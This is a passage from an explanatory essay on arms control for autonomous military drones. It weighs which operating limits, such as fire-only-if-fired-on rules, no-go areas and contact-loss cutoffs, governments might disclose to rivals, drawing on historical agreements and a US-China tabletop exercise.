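The same paper warns that a government may agree to a ceasefire but be unable to recall drones that have no radio link. Human forces have had this problem too. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. With drones, the enemy might mistake an attack they carry out after the ceasefire for treachery and resume the war.

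### What to tell a rival

These dangers are a reason to disclose some limits. The model for agreements to do so is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships. Horowitz and Scharre suggest several equivalents for autonomous systems, as ideas to examine rather than firm recommendations. Each would give a rival information that is useful in a crisis, and some would also help it in a fight.

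| Disclosure | What it prevents | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| "Our vehicles fire only if fired on" | A first shot by mistake | The first shot, and the freedom to crowd or jam them |
| Areas that autonomous systems will not enter | Chance encounters near borders or airliners | A safe area for the rival's own forces |
| Markings that show a vehicle is autonomous | Mistaking a machine's act for a human decision | Which vehicles to try to trick |
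| How a country tests its weapons, without the results | A race to skip testing | Help in building more reliable weapons |

A promise to fire only in reply can also help someone who wants a war. A third party could shoot at one of the vehicles and rely on it to shoot back at whichever ship was nearest. Sharing test methods carries a different risk, because it could make an enemy's weapons more reliable, and therefore more dangerous in a war but less likely to start one by accident.

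Rivals may not believe what they hear. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be only a software setting, which an army could change minutes after inspectors left. They favour a ban on autonomous weapons, supported by secure recorders that could later show whether a person had been in control. Horowitz and Scharre reply in effect that rivals can watch what a vehicle does, even if they can't read its code. Watching works for a peacetime rule about keeping a distance from other ships, but it would not show how the same vehicle behaves once its owner switches it to a wartime setting.

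Rules also fail when obeying them puts a military at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before attacking merchant ships, but a submarine that surfaced to comply became an easy target, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Agreements between the United States and China in 1998 and 2014 did not end dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. But in the 2020 clashes on the border between China and India, both armies mostly avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements, which probably kept deaths down.

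Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at CNAS, thinks the United States should publish rules for its uncrewed craft even if China does not. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game he convened with the Hoover Institution, in which both countries sent large uncrewed fleets into a crisis in the South China Sea. The experts who took part reached the same conclusion. Shugart argues that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" because it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway. He adds that one careful driver makes a road safer even if the other is reckless.

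That argument is strong for collision rules and weaker for anything an enemy could use in battle. The limits most worth disclosing are those that matter in a crisis but would help an enemy little in a war. A government could announce that its drones stop attacking within six hours of losing contact, so that a rival would know how long stray attacks might continue after a ceasefire. This would give away little if the drones' batteries last about that long. The two sides could avoid the spiral between their swarms if each promised never to send up more drones than it faced. Neither would have to reveal where its drones are or how they fly, and either could publicly withdraw its promise if war came.
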